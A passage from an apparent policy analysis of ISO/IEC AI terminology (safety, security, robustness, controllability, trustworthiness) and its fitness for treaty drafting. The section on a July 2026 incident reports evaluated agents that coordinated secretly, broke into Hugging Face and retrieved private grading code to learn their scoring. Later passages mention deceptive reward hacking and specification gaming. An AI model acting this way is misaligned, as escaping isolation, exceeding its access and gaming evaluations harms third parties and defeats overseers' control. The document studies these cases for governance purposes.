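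Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *Anquan* Is the Same"), adopts the contrast for Chinese engineers, whose language commonly uses one word for both ideas, but warns that it is not a complete definition. In Zhao's example, the maker of a self-driving car claims to have dealt with every hazardous situation it identified. An attacker then bypasses the check on software updates and installs one that changes how the car perceives the road. This is a security problem, but it invalidates the safety claim. Reviewers who treated safety and security as one kind of problem might ask only whether the maker's list of hazards was complete, and not how it protects its updates.

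Safety measures can also create openings for attackers. Zhao mentions emergency maintenance passwords and remote diagnostic connections, which help engineers deal with faults but give an intruder another way in. Zhao argues that safety and security still need separate terms, just as doctors need separate words for causes, symptoms and treatments, which are also closely connected. This argument works well for engineers, who can analyse the two properties separately and then study how they interact. It is less useful to treaty drafters, who have to assign an incident to a clause.

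Another weakness of the contrast is that it depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. Bloomfield and Rushby warn against drawing it too narrowly, around the equipment or the algorithm, when people are part of the wider system. An employee who sabotages a model is outside the system if the boundary is drawn around the model, which makes the sabotage a security problem. If the boundary includes the whole company, the employee is inside the system, and any resulting harm to the public looks like a safety problem. Two states could therefore agree on the contrast and still classify the same sabotage differently.

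### Intent

Some AI researchers instead distinguish safety from security by intent. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI safety as the avoidance of "unintended harmful outcomes" and AI security as an AI system's resilience against "intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations", which preserves confidentiality, integrity and availability. This definition of security combines the deliberate attacker of TS 5723 with the three properties of ISO/IEC 27000, and excludes unintentional threats such as floods.

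Their main reason is that accidents and attacks need different tools, which they illustrate with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. If noise changes the message, the checksum no longer matches and the receiver can tell. But an adversary who changes the message can calculate a new checksum to match. To prevent this, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. A system can therefore pass every test for accidental faults and still have no protection against attack.

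Lin and colleagues also argue that the distinction would help lawmakers, because rules on safety could emphasise testing before release, while rules on security could require cybersecurity standards and incident response plans. This seems right for many cases, and an agreement that required only one of these sets of measures would be clearly incomplete.

However, intent is hard to apply to misuse. For chatbots, Lin and colleagues list avoiding "inherently harmful instructions" under safety, and preventing deliberate misuse to produce disinformation or malicious code under security. A model that writes working malware could fall under either heading, depending on why the user asked for it. An inspector who tests the model before release can't judge that intent, because there is no user yet.

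The hospital case does not fit neatly into either of Lin and colleagues' formal definitions. The criminal intended the harm, so it is odd to call the outcome unintended, though the developer certainly did not intend it. The criminal also never attacked the model's data, algorithms or operations. In their discussion, Lin and colleagues count deliberate misuse, jailbreaks and prompt injection (input written to override a model's instructions) as security matters, but their definition of security covers jailbreaks much better than it covers a user who just asks the model for help and gets it.

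Misuse, which is one of the things an agreement on AI would most likely address, is therefore a safety problem if classified by the direction of harm, as in Bloomfield and Rushby's contrast, and a security problem if classified by intent, as in Lin and colleagues' account. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which Lin and colleagues quote, includes preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes" in safety and limits security to resilience against "technical interference" such as cyberattacks and leaks. Lin and colleagues accept that this broad use of "safety" can suit public discussion, but think it is too imprecise for choosing safeguards.

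*Security-First AI* (2025) defines security as protection from external attacks and "internal corruptions", and safety as operating as intended without inadvertent harm. It puts accountability under safety, whereas a note to the 2018 ISO/IEC 27000 definition lists accountability among the properties that information security can involve. Researchers have not settled on a boundary that negotiators could copy. It would be safer for an agreement to list the acts it covers, such as theft of weights, jailbreaks and help with cyberattacks, than to rely on "safety" and "security" to cover everything.

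### SC 27 and ISO/IEC 27090

Within JTC 1, Subcommittee 27 (SC 27) handles most security work, writing standards on information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection. DIN, the German standards body, runs its secretariat, and ANSI runs SC 42's. SC 42 took its definitions of availability and reliability from SC 27's ISO/IEC 27000, and SC 27 uses SC 42's vocabulary when it writes about AI.

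SC 27's main document on AI is ISO/IEC 27090, which covers security threats to AI systems. SC 27's working group on security controls and services began the project in 2022, and ISO/IEC (2026) published the result as an International Standard on 14 October 2026. The standard is meant to help organisations detect and reduce these threats and understand their consequences. It gives guidance rather than requirements, so a state would have to turn its advice into rules before measuring a developer's compliance against it.

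IsecT (2026), in *ISO/IEC 27090*, a guide by an information security company, describes the contents. The standard covers at least a dozen kinds of attack, with about a page on each, which describes the attack, its possible consequences and ways to detect and mitigate it. They include:

- poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information in the training data or tampers with the model;
- evasion, in which carefully made inputs mislead the model;
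- membership inference and model inversion, which reveal information about the training data;
- model stealing;
- prompt injection.

An annex relates the attacks to the stages of an AI system's life cycle and to the assets at risk. The list of attacks is probably more useful to negotiators than any of the three definitions because it identifies specific acts. These include model stealing, which TS 5723 may leave out, and prompt injection, which none of the three definitions clearly covers.

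According to IsecT, ISO/IEC 27090 largely disregards accidents, design flaws and insider threats, although SC 27's own definition of information security is broad enough to include all three. The standard also addresses attacks that concern the owner of an AI system, not harm that people do to others with one. The hospital case is therefore outside the standard, as it is outside the definitions. A government that promised to apply ISO/IEC 27090 to every developer in its territory would be making no commitment about that kind of misuse.

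SC 27's definitions have also become less stable. In July 2026, SC 27 replaced the 2018 edition of ISO/IEC 27000, which had been the vocabulary for the whole series. The new edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), is "no longer a terminology document", according to its foreword. *Slimline ISO/IEC 27000 published* (2026), a note on the new edition, counts 65 definitions removed and 12 remaining.

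The 2025 draft kept *information security*, *confidentiality*, *integrity* and *availability*, but it had no entry for *reliability*, which ISO/IEC 22989 takes from the 2018 edition, or for *vulnerability*, which TR 24028 takes from the same edition. Suppose an agreement signed in 2025 had required developers to report every "vulnerability, as defined in ISO/IEC 27000", without naming an edition. The reference would have moved to the new edition in July 2026. If the published text follows the draft on this point, the word would no longer have a definition there, even though nobody had voted to change the agreement.

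### National security

When governments discuss AI security, they often mean national security. Zhao recounts that the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and made national security and criminal misuse central to its mission. The hospital case is criminal misuse, so part of what the institute calls security falls outside all three ISO/IEC definitions.

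The definitions also leave out national security. In TR 24028 and ISO/IEC 27000, security means protecting information, and in TS 5723 it means protecting a system. None of them covers protecting a state from what another state does with its own information and systems. If State A trains a model to plan missile strikes and guards it perfectly, the model is secure under every definition, but State B will consider it a threat to its national security. The better State A guards the model, the less State B can find out about it. Likewise, if a company publishes the weights of a powerful model, it has authorised everyone to have them, so confidentiality has not been breached, whatever other governments think of the release.

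The word "unauthorized" causes a related problem, because none of the definitions specifies who gives the authorisation. This is usually clear within a company but not between states. If State B's intelligence service steals a model from a company in State A, State B's law may well have authorised the theft. If State A orders the company to hand the same model to its army, the transfer is lawful there and need not count as a breach. An agreement would need to state whose permission counts, and this would probably have to be the model's owner or the state where the owner keeps the weights.

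Applying a definition of *security* too broadly within a treaty also carries a risk. Many trade agreements let a party set aside its obligations to protect its "essential security interests". If an AI agreement contained such an exception and defined *security* throughout as TS 5723 does, a party could argue that the exception covered only attacks on computer systems. Another party would answer that the exception obviously referred to national security. Drafters could avoid the dispute by defining only *information security* and using that full term wherever they mean the protection of weights and other data.

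## Robustness and controllability

Unlike safety and security, robustness and controllability are defined in the central vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, so an agreement could cite it for both. But if the definitions are read literally, no system can be robust, and a system needs very little to count as controllable.

### "Any" and "a variety of"

ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (July 2022), defines robustness as the "ability of a system to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". ISO/IEC TS 5723, published the same month, adopts this definition but changes "any" to "a variety of". Its source line notes the change but does not explain it.

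Nobody can show that a system is robust in the first sense, because tests cannot cover every circumstance and a single failure refutes the claim. Some failures are certain, since every AI system stops performing when its power supply fails. The definition may have been meant for unusual inputs rather than power cuts, but its wording covers both. TR 24029-1, the 2021 overview of robustness, uses the same phrase and explains in a note that the definition is broad so as not to exclude hardware failure. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 reproduces this note in its matrix. A state that promised to deploy only systems that are robust in this sense could not deploy any AI system without breaking its promise.

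The wording in TS 5723 has the opposite weakness. It does not specify who picks the circumstances in which a system is tested, and that choice decides whether the system counts as robust. A company could test a self-driving lorry in sunshine, in drizzle and at dusk, but never on ice, and still call it robust because it was tested in a variety of circumstances. A government in a cold country would have no basis in the definition for objecting.

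Both definitions also refer to "its" level of performance, which is whatever level the system already has. ISO/IEC 22989 defines *performance* only as a "measurable result". A model that explains how to grow a dangerous virus equally well in forty languages would therefore be robust if performance means helpfulness. It would also be robust if performance means the share of dangerous requests it refuses, because that share is zero in every language. An agreement would need to set a minimum level of performance as well as a measure.

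Robustness is easy to confuse with reliability and resilience. Reliability is the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results", meaning that a system keeps doing what its makers intended. Resilience is the "ability of a system to recover operational condition quickly following an incident". A diagnostic model that goes down in a power cut and is back within a minute is resilient but not robust.

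### A guarantee for one input

The ISO/IEC 24029 series makes robustness testable by replacing "any circumstances" with a specified set of circumstances. Part 2, *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), covers formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a system has a property. An engineer describes the network as a mathematical function, states a requirement, and runs a tool that returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

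A typical requirement starts from a single input. In one of the standard's examples, a network has correctly labelled a photograph as a car, and the requirement is that it also gives the label "car" to every image made by rotating the photograph by up to 5 degrees. The general form uses a distance, ε (epsilon). For every input within distance ε of the original input x, the output has to stay acceptable:

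for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) is acceptable

For a classifier, "acceptable" usually means that the label stays the same.

A very small classifier shows how such a proof works. It takes two numbers, multiplies the first by 2 and the second by −1, and adds the results. If the score is above zero the answer is "yes", and if it is below zero the answer is "no". For the input (1, 0.5) the score is:

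2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5

The answer is therefore "yes". Now let an attacker change each number by up to ε. The most damaging choice is to lower the first number by ε, which takes 2ε off the score, and to raise the second by ε, which takes off another ε. The score falls to 1.5 − 3ε, and it reaches zero when:

ε = 1.5/3 = 0.5

This calculation proves that the answer stays "yes" for any ε below 0.5. For an ε of 0.6, the input (0.4, 1.1) is a counterexample because it scores −0.3.

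The guarantee holds only for that input. The same classifier gives the input (0.2, 0.3) a score of 0.1, so a change of just over 0.033 to each number would flip the answer. ISO/IEC 24029-2 calls such guarantees local and states that they do not extend to other samples. Global guarantees hold for all possible inputs, but engineers find them harder to specify unless each input number has a clear meaning, as in an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

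The figure of 0.5 also depends on how the engineer measures distance, which here is the largest change to any one number in the input. With the straight-line distance between the two inputs, the margin would be 1.5/√5, or about 0.67. Two inspectorates could therefore correctly report different margins for the same classifier and input, so an agreement that set a value for ε would also have to specify the distance measure.

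Real networks are far more complicated than a weighted sum, so engineers often compute only a bound on the margin. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, discuss this for railways, where a network might have to recognise a signal or an obstacle on the track. They quote the "any circumstances" definition but explain that researchers mostly treat robustness as a property of a model on a given input. One method they consider promising is to build networks with a controlled Lipschitz constant, a number K such that the output never changes by more than K times the change in the input. In the small example K is 3, so the margin was 1.5 divided by 3.

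A proof of this kind gives a lower bound on the true margin, and a successful attack gives an upper bound. If engineers can prove that no change below 0.3 flips the label, and an attacker finds a change of 0.6 that does, the true margin is between 0.3 and 0.6. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues suggest that the system should fall back on a slower method or a person when the proven margin is too small.

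A proof of robustness does not show that a network's label is correct. If the network has mistaken a red signal for a green one, the proof shows that it will make the same mistake with every similar picture. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues note that developers typically aim for 80–99% accuracy in AI models, while the strictest railway safety level allows less than one dangerous failure per function in 100 million hours.

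### What the guarantee means for a language model

ISO/IEC 24029-2 has an entry for transformers, the type of network behind large language models, and states in its introduction that formal methods apply to all types of neural network, although they can scale badly. Scale is a severe problem for language models. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 100-token prompt has about 2 × 10¹⁹ variants that differ from it in exactly three tokens, and testing them at a million per second would take more than 600,000 years. Formal methods avoid testing each variant by reasoning about whole sets of inputs at once, but this gets harder as the network grows.

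Even with unlimited computing power, it would be unclear what to prove about a language model's robustness. A small change to a photograph rarely turns a car into something else, but deleting "not" from "do not open the valve" reverses the instruction, and the model should respond differently. A user can also rewrite a request for a nerve agent as a scene in a novel, changing almost every word while still asking for the same thing. The number of words that differ between two texts is therefore a poor guide to whether the model should treat them alike. Engineers can instead measure the distance between the lists of numbers into which a model converts words, but most lists close to a real word's correspond to no text that a user could type.

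A chatbot can also word its answer differently each time, so checking whether its output is "unchanged" is the wrong test. Someone has to decide which answers are acceptable instead.

A guarantee is more realistic for a small component, such as a filter that labels each prompt as allowed or blocked. A developer might prove that no change of up to three characters flips the filter's label on any of 10,000 listed prompts. The proof would be useful, and an inspector could check it. But it would not cover jailbreaks in which people translate the same requests, put them inside a story or spread them over several messages.

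Statistical tests are the main alternative. ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), the December 2025 draft of Part 3, repeats the "any circumstances" definition but calls it a "general goal" with several related underlying properties. It requires the testing organisation to document the system's intended domain of use and the kind of unusual conditions being tested. For the main methods, the organisation must also set a threshold in advance, and the system counts as robust in that respect if its performance drops by less than the threshold.

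This is a sensible fix because it replaces an impossible claim with one that a test can refute. But it lets the organisation choose the domain, the conditions and the threshold. The draft's example is a speech recogniser for German as people speak it in Germany. Its domain includes background noise and borrowed English words but excludes Austrian German. If Germany and Austria both signed an agreement on robust AI, a German company could meet the standard without testing its system on any Austrians. An agreement could address this by having a joint inspectorate make these choices.

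For text, the draft suggests tests such as swapping neighbouring characters to imitate typing errors, or adding random web addresses to social media posts, and counting how often the output changes. The draft acknowledges that its sampling methods cannot give the kind of guarantee that a formal proof can. If one prompt in 10 million makes a model misbehave, a tester who tries 100,000 random prompts has a 99% chance of finding nothing. An attacker needs only one such prompt and can search for it deliberately.

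Another property, *reachability*, applies to AI agents, which take actions as well as producing text. It concerns whether an agent can get into a particular set of states in a given environment. Governments would want to know something close to this about a dangerous agent, such as whether it can ever gain access to a power station. But an agent can take so many different sequences of actions that a tester may miss the few that matter. ISO/IEC recommends statistical methods here only when the range of possible outputs is small enough, and that range is far too large for an agent that can write any text or run any program.

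The draft also allows an organisation to achieve robustness by detecting trouble and handing control to an operator, which helps only if the operator can take control.

### Who can intervene

ISO/IEC 22989 defines controllability as the property that "allows a human or another external agent to intervene in the system's functioning". Almost any system with a power switch meets this definition. The definition does not specify how quickly an intervention must take effect or who may make it, so a stolen model that follows the thief's instructions also counts as controllable.

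The words "another external agent" could matter a great deal in an agreement. TS 8200, ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), treats an AI system with control features as two connected systems, one that does the AI work and one that provides the control and counts as the external agent. A developer could therefore build in a monitoring program that supervises the model and call the product controllable, even if no person ever watches it. The specification defines a *controller* as "authorized", which excludes a thief, but it deliberately leaves open "who or what is in charge of the controlling". States that want people to hold this power would have to write "human" into the obligation.

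In other respects TS 8200 is stricter than the vocabulary. It sets two conditions for controllability. The system must represent its states to the controller well enough to be controlled, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions. An off switch meets only the second condition, and operators who cannot tell what a model is doing do not know when to use it.

Suppose a model runs a city's water supply under an automatic supervisor, and a human operator wants to take over. The valves and pumps that accept commands are the *control points*. The supervisor releases them (*disengagement of control*), and the operator takes them over (*engagement of control*), which can include a confirmation. Together, these steps are a *transfer of control*. The transfer changes who can give orders but does not itself move a valve. To hand control back, the operator releases the control points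 and the supervisor takes them over again.

Under ISO/IEC TS 8200, a transfer of control should ideally stay within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity, and interrupt the system and the controller as little as possible. Designers also have to deal with uncertainty on both sides. The operator of the waterworks may not know what the model was about to do, for instance, and the model may not detect that someone else is now in charge. These are good engineering principles, but "reasonable" sets no numerical limit. Ten minutes may be fast enough for a reservoir but far too slow for software agents that take thousands of actions in that time, so an agreement would need a time limit for each type of system. Even a timely transfer does not undo what has already happened, and TS 8200 warns that some side effects are irreversible.

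Some of the specification's terms would need care in a legal text. A *safe state* is one that "does not have or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control". This meaning of "safe" is much broader than those in Guide 51 and TS 5723, since a consequence can be unwanted without harming anyone. The specification also applies the definition inconsistently. In one example, an AI system blocks a loan because it has wrongly predicted that the borrower will not repay. The specification concludes that this failure does not put the system in an unsafe state, although the applicant would surely regard the refusal as an unwanted consequence.

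The specification classifies uncertain system states as unsafe, but it also says that developers of deep learning systems can never identify every state in advance. A country that promised to keep its AI systems in safe states at all times therefore could not know whether it was keeping the promise.

An *out of control state* is an unsafe state in which the system "cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions". This definition fits a machine with a broken radio link, but it fits less well when a model receives an order to stop, is able to stop and carries on. A government accused of a breach could argue that such a model was never out of control because it could have carried out the order. A note lists "system defection" among the causes, which might cover disobedience, but "defection" is more likely a mistake for "defect". An agreement that used this definition should replace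 "cannot" with "cannot or does not".

### A narrow meaning of autonomy

ISO/IEC 22989 defines an autonomous system as one that can change its own goal or "intended domain of use" when nothing outside the system intervenes, controls it or oversees it. This is narrower than everyday usage, in which any system that works by itself is autonomous. The standard calls a system *automated* if it only works without human intervention under specified conditions. A self-driving taxi is therefore automated, however well it drives, unless it can switch from carrying passengers to another task on its own.

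This difference could undermine an agreement on weapons. A drone that searches an area, selects a person and fires without human approval is ordinarily called an autonomous weapon. Under ISO/IEC 22989, it is an automated one if it cannot change its own goal or domain of use. A treaty that banned autonomous weapons "as defined in ISO/IEC 22989" would permit such a drone.

Other ISO/IEC documents define autonomy differently. TR 29119-11 (2020) defines it as the ability to work "for sustained periods without human intervention", which is close to everyday usage and would cover the drone. TR 24028 (2020) defines it as being governed by rules that result from self-learning. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 marks both definitions as deprecated in its matrix, but the two reports are still in the catalogue.

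ISO/IEC 22989 contrasts autonomy with *heteronomy*, the characteristic of a system "operating under the constraint of external intervention, control or oversight". The two are not exact opposites, because autonomy depends on what a system can do, while heteronomy depends on the conditions under which it is operating. A system that could change its own goal if left alone might therefore be heteronomous as long as someone is watching it. According to a note in TS 5723, a controllable system is heteronomous. TS 8200 describes heteronomous systems as ranging from "no external control" to direct control, although a system with no external control hardly seems to be constrained by it. Negotiators would do better to avoid both terms and describe the human decision they want to require.

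### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for their cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, another company's platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

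This is not clearly a failure of controllability under ISO/IEC 22989, though most people would call it a loss of control. If OpenAI's staff could have shut the agents down at any moment, the agents were controllable throughout the attack, because the definition requires only that someone can intervene, not that anyone notices the need to. The isolation of the agents clearly failed, but neither ISO/IEC 22989 nor TS 8200 includes isolation or containment in its definition of controllability.

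There is a better case under TS 8200, which requires a system to represent its states to the controller. While the staff did not know that the agents were communicating, they could not see what the group was doing. But this argument treats the 1,200 agents as one system. TS 8200 defines a *system* as parts that together show a "stated behaviour or meaning" that the individual parts do not, and nobody had stated that these agents would work together. If each agent is a separate system, OpenAI could argue that each one was controllable. An agreement should specify that controllability applies to groups of agents as well as to individual agents.

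It is also doubtful whether the agents were autonomous in the sense of ISO/IEC 22989. They acted outside the domain that OpenAI intended, but that is different from modifying the domain. Their goal may not have changed either, if they pursued a high score throughout. Under this definition, hundreds of agents could therefore attack a company without being told to and still count as automated rather than autonomous.

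For Hugging Face, the break-in was a security failure under the two definitions that protect information, assuming the agents reached data they had no right to see. It is less clear whether the break-in was a security failure under TS 5723, because even if software can have intentions, agents that wanted to learn about a scoring system were not necessarily trying to damage anything. OpenAI also had a security failure. According to a company statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents changed evaluation settings on 19 July and retrieved private grading code from OpenAI's research computers. Changing the settings breached integrity, and retrieving the code breached confidentiality.

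The case for a safety failure is weaker. Under Guide 51, copying data is harm only if data counts as property. TS 5723 also covers danger to property, but only "under defined conditions". If those conditions included isolation, OpenAI could argue that the definition no longer applied once the agents had got out. This would be perverse, because the system's escape would exempt it from the test of safety.

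On balance, the incident was a failure of information security, arguably a failure of controllability under TS 8200, and probably not a failure of safety. This is awkward for an agreement because an obligation to keep systems secure would fall partly on the victim, as in the hospital case, while the obligations that seem to fit the developer's part best depend on the definitions that apply least clearly.

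### No entries for misalignment

Researchers would describe the incident in terms that the ISO/IEC vocabulary lacks, such as *alignment*, which means getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. The matrix of terms from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 does not include alignment, deception or loss of control. TS 8200, which came out about two years later, does not define them either, although it uses "loss of control" in its definition of a safe state, one of its central terms.

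ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), the draft amendment on generative AI, describes AI alignment in its explanatory text as an "endeavour" to align systems with the "values and expectations of humans". This wording would make a poor obligation, because a developer could meet it without succeeding and the text does not specify which humans. Two governments that disagreed about whether a chatbot should criticise a ruling party could each call their own chatbot aligned.

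ISO's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*, an undated early draft, has the fullest discussion of misalignment. It lists avoiding "uncontrollable model autonomy" as an objective, and gives the example of "deceptive reward hacking", in which a model learns to act differently under human supervision in order to earn higher rewards. This is a concern for any agreement that relies on inspections, because a model could behave well during an inspection and badly afterwards. The draft takes all its definitions from ISO/IEC 22989 and a related standard on machine learning, but its use of "autonomy" does not match the definition in ISO/IEC 22989, because a model that deceives its supervisors to earn rewards may not have changed its goal.

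The draft also uses "deception" in another sense, for systems that mislead the public, and groups this with incitement under "societal-scale specification gaming". AI researchers normally use *specification gaming* for a system that follows its instructions literally but defeats their purpose, for example by tampering with the grading to raise its score. A negotiator who learned the phrase from this draft and an engineer who learned it from research would mean different things by it.

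Two existing terms cover part of the gap. *Predictability* in ISO/IEC 22989 is the property that "enables reliable assumptions by stakeholders" about a system's output, and a model that behaves differently when unobserved lacks this property. Such a model arguably also fails the condition in TS 8200 that a system must represent its states to its controller, because it misrepresents them. However, neither term distinguishes deception from ordinary confusion. For example, a badly made model that gives erratic answers is also unpredictable.

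The definition of an *AI system* also poses a problem, because it describes a system that produces outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives". If an agent has replaced those objectives with its own, a government could argue that the agent is no longer an AI system and that the agreement no longer applies to it. The better reading is that the definition describes what people built the system to do, but drafters should not leave this to interpretation. They could state that the agreement covers a system whatever objectives it comes to pursue, and prohibit specific conduct, such as continuing after an order to stop or acting on computers that its operator has not assigned to it.

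## Trustworthiness and the two meanings of verification

*Trustworthiness* is the broadest of the terms an agreement might borrow, and ISO and IEC are unusually consistent about its wording. ISO/IEC 22989 defines it as the "ability to meet stakeholder expectations in a verifiable way". TR 24028 and TS 5723 use the same definition, except that they have "stakeholders'" in place of "stakeholder". An agreement could therefore cite any of the three documents without the conflicts between definitions that affect *safety* and *security*. But the definition doesn't specify who the stakeholders are, what they expect or who does the verifying.

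### From an advisory group to three documents

AG 7, a JTC 1 advisory group, proposed the definition in 2019. ISO/IEC records that the group held seven online meetings, with a little over 20 participants on average, and one two-day meeting in person. The group collected what many committees had written about trust and looked for common elements, which may explain why the definition is so general. In November 2019 JTC 1 dissolved AG 7 and created a permanent group, WG 13. SC 42 published the definition in TR 24028 in May 2020 and then copied it into ISO/IEC 22989, and WG 13 put it in TS 5723.

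Twenty national bodies now have members in WG 13, including those of the United States, China, Russia, Germany and France. Their work may still change the definition. WG 13's main project, *Trustworthiness — Overview and concepts*, had reached the draft International Standard ballot by October 2026. The group has also set up a subgroup to look for gaps between the vocabularies of its projects. WG 13 needs a new convenor because the present one announced his resignation shortly before the September 2026 meeting.

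The French versions are less consistent than the English ones. ISO/IEC 22989 translates "trustworthiness" as *crédibilité*, but the French title of ISO/IEC TR 24028, *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020), uses *fiabilité*, the ordinary French word for reliability. TR 24028 lists reliability as only one of several characteristics of trustworthiness.

### Lists that do not match

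Notes under the definition give examples of these characteristics. The notes differ between documents, and ISO/IEC 22989 has a further list in the headings of its later clause on trustworthiness:

| Place | Characteristics |
|---|---|
| Notes in TR 24028 and ISO/IEC 22989 | reliability, availability, resilience, security, privacy, safety, accountability, transparency, integrity, authenticity, quality, usability |
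| Note in TS 5723 | the same twelve, plus accuracy, controllability and robustness |
| Clause headings in ISO/IEC 22989 | robustness, reliability, resilience, controllability, explainability, predictability, transparency, bias and fairness |

Only reliability, resilience and transparency appear in all three rows. ISO/IEC 22989 is itself inconsistent, because it discusses robustness and controllability as parts of trustworthiness but leaves both out of its note.

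None of the lists is binding. The notes introduce their examples with "for instance", and under another note, the characteristics that apply depend on the context, sector and product. A government could therefore call a system trustworthy without showing that it is safe or secure, if it argued that other characteristics mattered more in that context. An agreement meant to require particular characteristics would have to name them.

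### One chatbot, two governments

A more serious objection is that the definition cannot settle a dispute between states, because it has no content until someone supplies the expectations. Suppose State A forbids any mention of a massacre that its army committed forty years ago, while State B regards the massacre as an established fact that every history lesson should cover. Inspectors from both countries put 1,000 questions about it to a chatbot, which refuses to answer 990 of them. Both governments accept the figure. State A finds the chatbot trustworthy because it verifiably meets the government's expectations, and State B finds it untrustworthy on the same evidence.

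The argument has three premises:

1. A system is trustworthy if it meets stakeholders' expectations, whatever those are.
2. States are stakeholders.
3. States' expectations of the same system can conflict.

It follows that one system can be trustworthy to one state and not to another, even if the two agree about every fact.

The characteristics of trustworthiness can depend on someone's point of view as much as trustworthiness itself does. Someone could cite accuracy, for example, against the first premise, because it seems to favour the state that wants the truth. But ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (2022) defines *accuracy* as closeness to the true values "or the values accepted as being true". If State A's official death toll is 40 and historians elsewhere put it at 900, State A can argue that 40 is the accepted value.

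The second premise is easy to defend. TR 24028 defines a stakeholder as "any individual, group or organization" that can affect a decision or activity, be affected by it or "perceive itself to be affected". *ISO and IEC Make Foundational Standard on Artificial Intelligence Publicly Available*, a summary by the software company Holistic AI, quotes the same definition from ISO/IEC 22989, which also includes "relevant authorities" among its stakeholder roles. The drafters may have had a country's own regulators in mind, but the definition also covers a foreign government that merely believes a chatbot affects it and a terrorist group that hopes to use one.

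The definition of *stakeholder* is so wide that whether a system is trustworthy depends heavily on how many stakeholders it has to satisfy. If it has to satisfy all of them, no chatbot can be trustworthy once someone asks it about the massacre. If one is enough, a model built to write fraudulent emails is trustworthy because it does what the fraudsters expect. The only workable reading is that the system has to satisfy certain stakeholders, but the definition does not identify them.

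The third premise depends on whether "expectations" means demands or predictions. If it means predictions, the chatbot meets both states' expectations and the conflict disappears, because State B knows how the chatbot behaves and correctly predicts a refusal. But under that reading, a model that always helps people make nerve agents would be trustworthy to everyone who knew that it did. The notes also describe expectations as something that engineers have to ensure a system meets, which suggests that the word means demands.

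The word "ability" allows a better solution. A chatbot that refuses a request in State A and answers it in State B is able to meet both governments' expectations, and a developer could build one. This would settle many disputes about content, but not those in which State B objects to what people in State A cannot read, or State A objects to what its citizens read abroad.

This conflict is harder to resolve than the one over the insulin system, because no single answer about the massacre can satisfy both governments. An insulin system that met State B's stricter limit would also have satisfied State A.

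### A frame with blanks

Defenders of the definition can reply that negotiators need neutral wording like this. States that disagree about history, religion and free speech will never agree on one account of what makes AI trustworthy, but they could agree on a general definition and work out the specifics together. The definition seems deliberately open, since the scope of TR 24028 explicitly excludes specifying levels of trustworthiness.

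The reply works if the parties do supply the missing details. They could agree that every system must refuse to help build biological weapons, list the tests that would show this, and leave the massacre to national law. Drafters could then use the definition as a checklist of what to specify: whose expectations count, what they are and how to confirm that a system meets them. The word "verifiable" would also exclude promises that nobody can check, such as that a model will "respect humanity".

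Once drafters have specified what "trustworthy" requires, they no longer need the word. "Each Party shall deploy only trustworthy AI systems, meaning systems that pass the tests in Annex A" creates the same obligation as "Each Party shall deploy only AI systems that pass the tests in Annex A". The shorter version is safer because nobody can argue that "trustworthy" adds a further requirement.

Suppose an agreement required each party to deploy "trustworthy" systems, as defined in ISO/IEC 22989, without specifying which stakeholders and expectations count. State A is a stakeholder in any chatbot that discusses its army. It could argue that State B breaks the agreement whenever a chatbot in State B answers questions about the massacre, and so use a treaty on AI safety to extend its censorship abroad. State B could complain whenever a chatbot in State A refuses to answer such questions. Diplomats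 sometimes choose a vague word so that both sides can sign, and "trustworthy" might do no harm in a preamble, but it is a poor choice for an obligation.

The European Union's expert group on AI says that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. Portail Qualité's *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a Luxembourg government information sheet, prints this formula beside the ISO/IEC list. It is more specific than "stakeholder expectations", but it would not settle the dispute. In State A, a chatbot must refuse to discuss the massacre to be lawful, and the two governments would disagree about whether that refusal is ethical.

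### How researchers use the characteristics

If researchers had agreed on which characteristics matter and how to measure them, negotiators could use their answer. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, looked for such agreement in the proceedings of AIES and FAccT, two leading conferences on AI ethics. They found 241 papers from 2018 to 2025 that contained the word "trustworthiness", kept the 43 that discussed it in substance, and recorded which characteristics each one mentioned, using TS 5723 as a reference.

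Transparency appeared in 21 of the 43 papers and accountability in 12. The characteristics closest to the concerns of an AI safety agreement were much rarer, with controllability in five papers, robustness and security in four each, and safety in three. Mehrotra and colleagues set out to apply the ISO/IEC list, but two of the characteristics they counted as ISO dimensions, explainability (12 papers) and provenance (two), are not in TS 5723.

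These counts show that the word "trustworthiness" has no settled emphasis. A negotiator who learned it from this literature would think first of transparency, while one who learned it from engineers might think of robustness. The counts don't show that AI researchers in general neglect safety, because FAccT is a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, and people who study attacks on neural networks mostly publish elsewhere.

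More worryingly, 34 of the 43 papers did not explicitly describe any way to verify or validate trustworthiness. Of the other nine, five used surveys, the most common method. Surveys are a reasonable way to find out what stakeholders expect, but a poor way to confirm that a system meets those expectations. They mainly measure *trust*, which TR 24028 defines separately from trustworthiness as the degree of confidence that a system "will behave as intended". People could place a great deal of trust in a charming chatbot that is not trustworthy. Mehrotra and colleagues criticise the field for confusing trust with trustworthiness.

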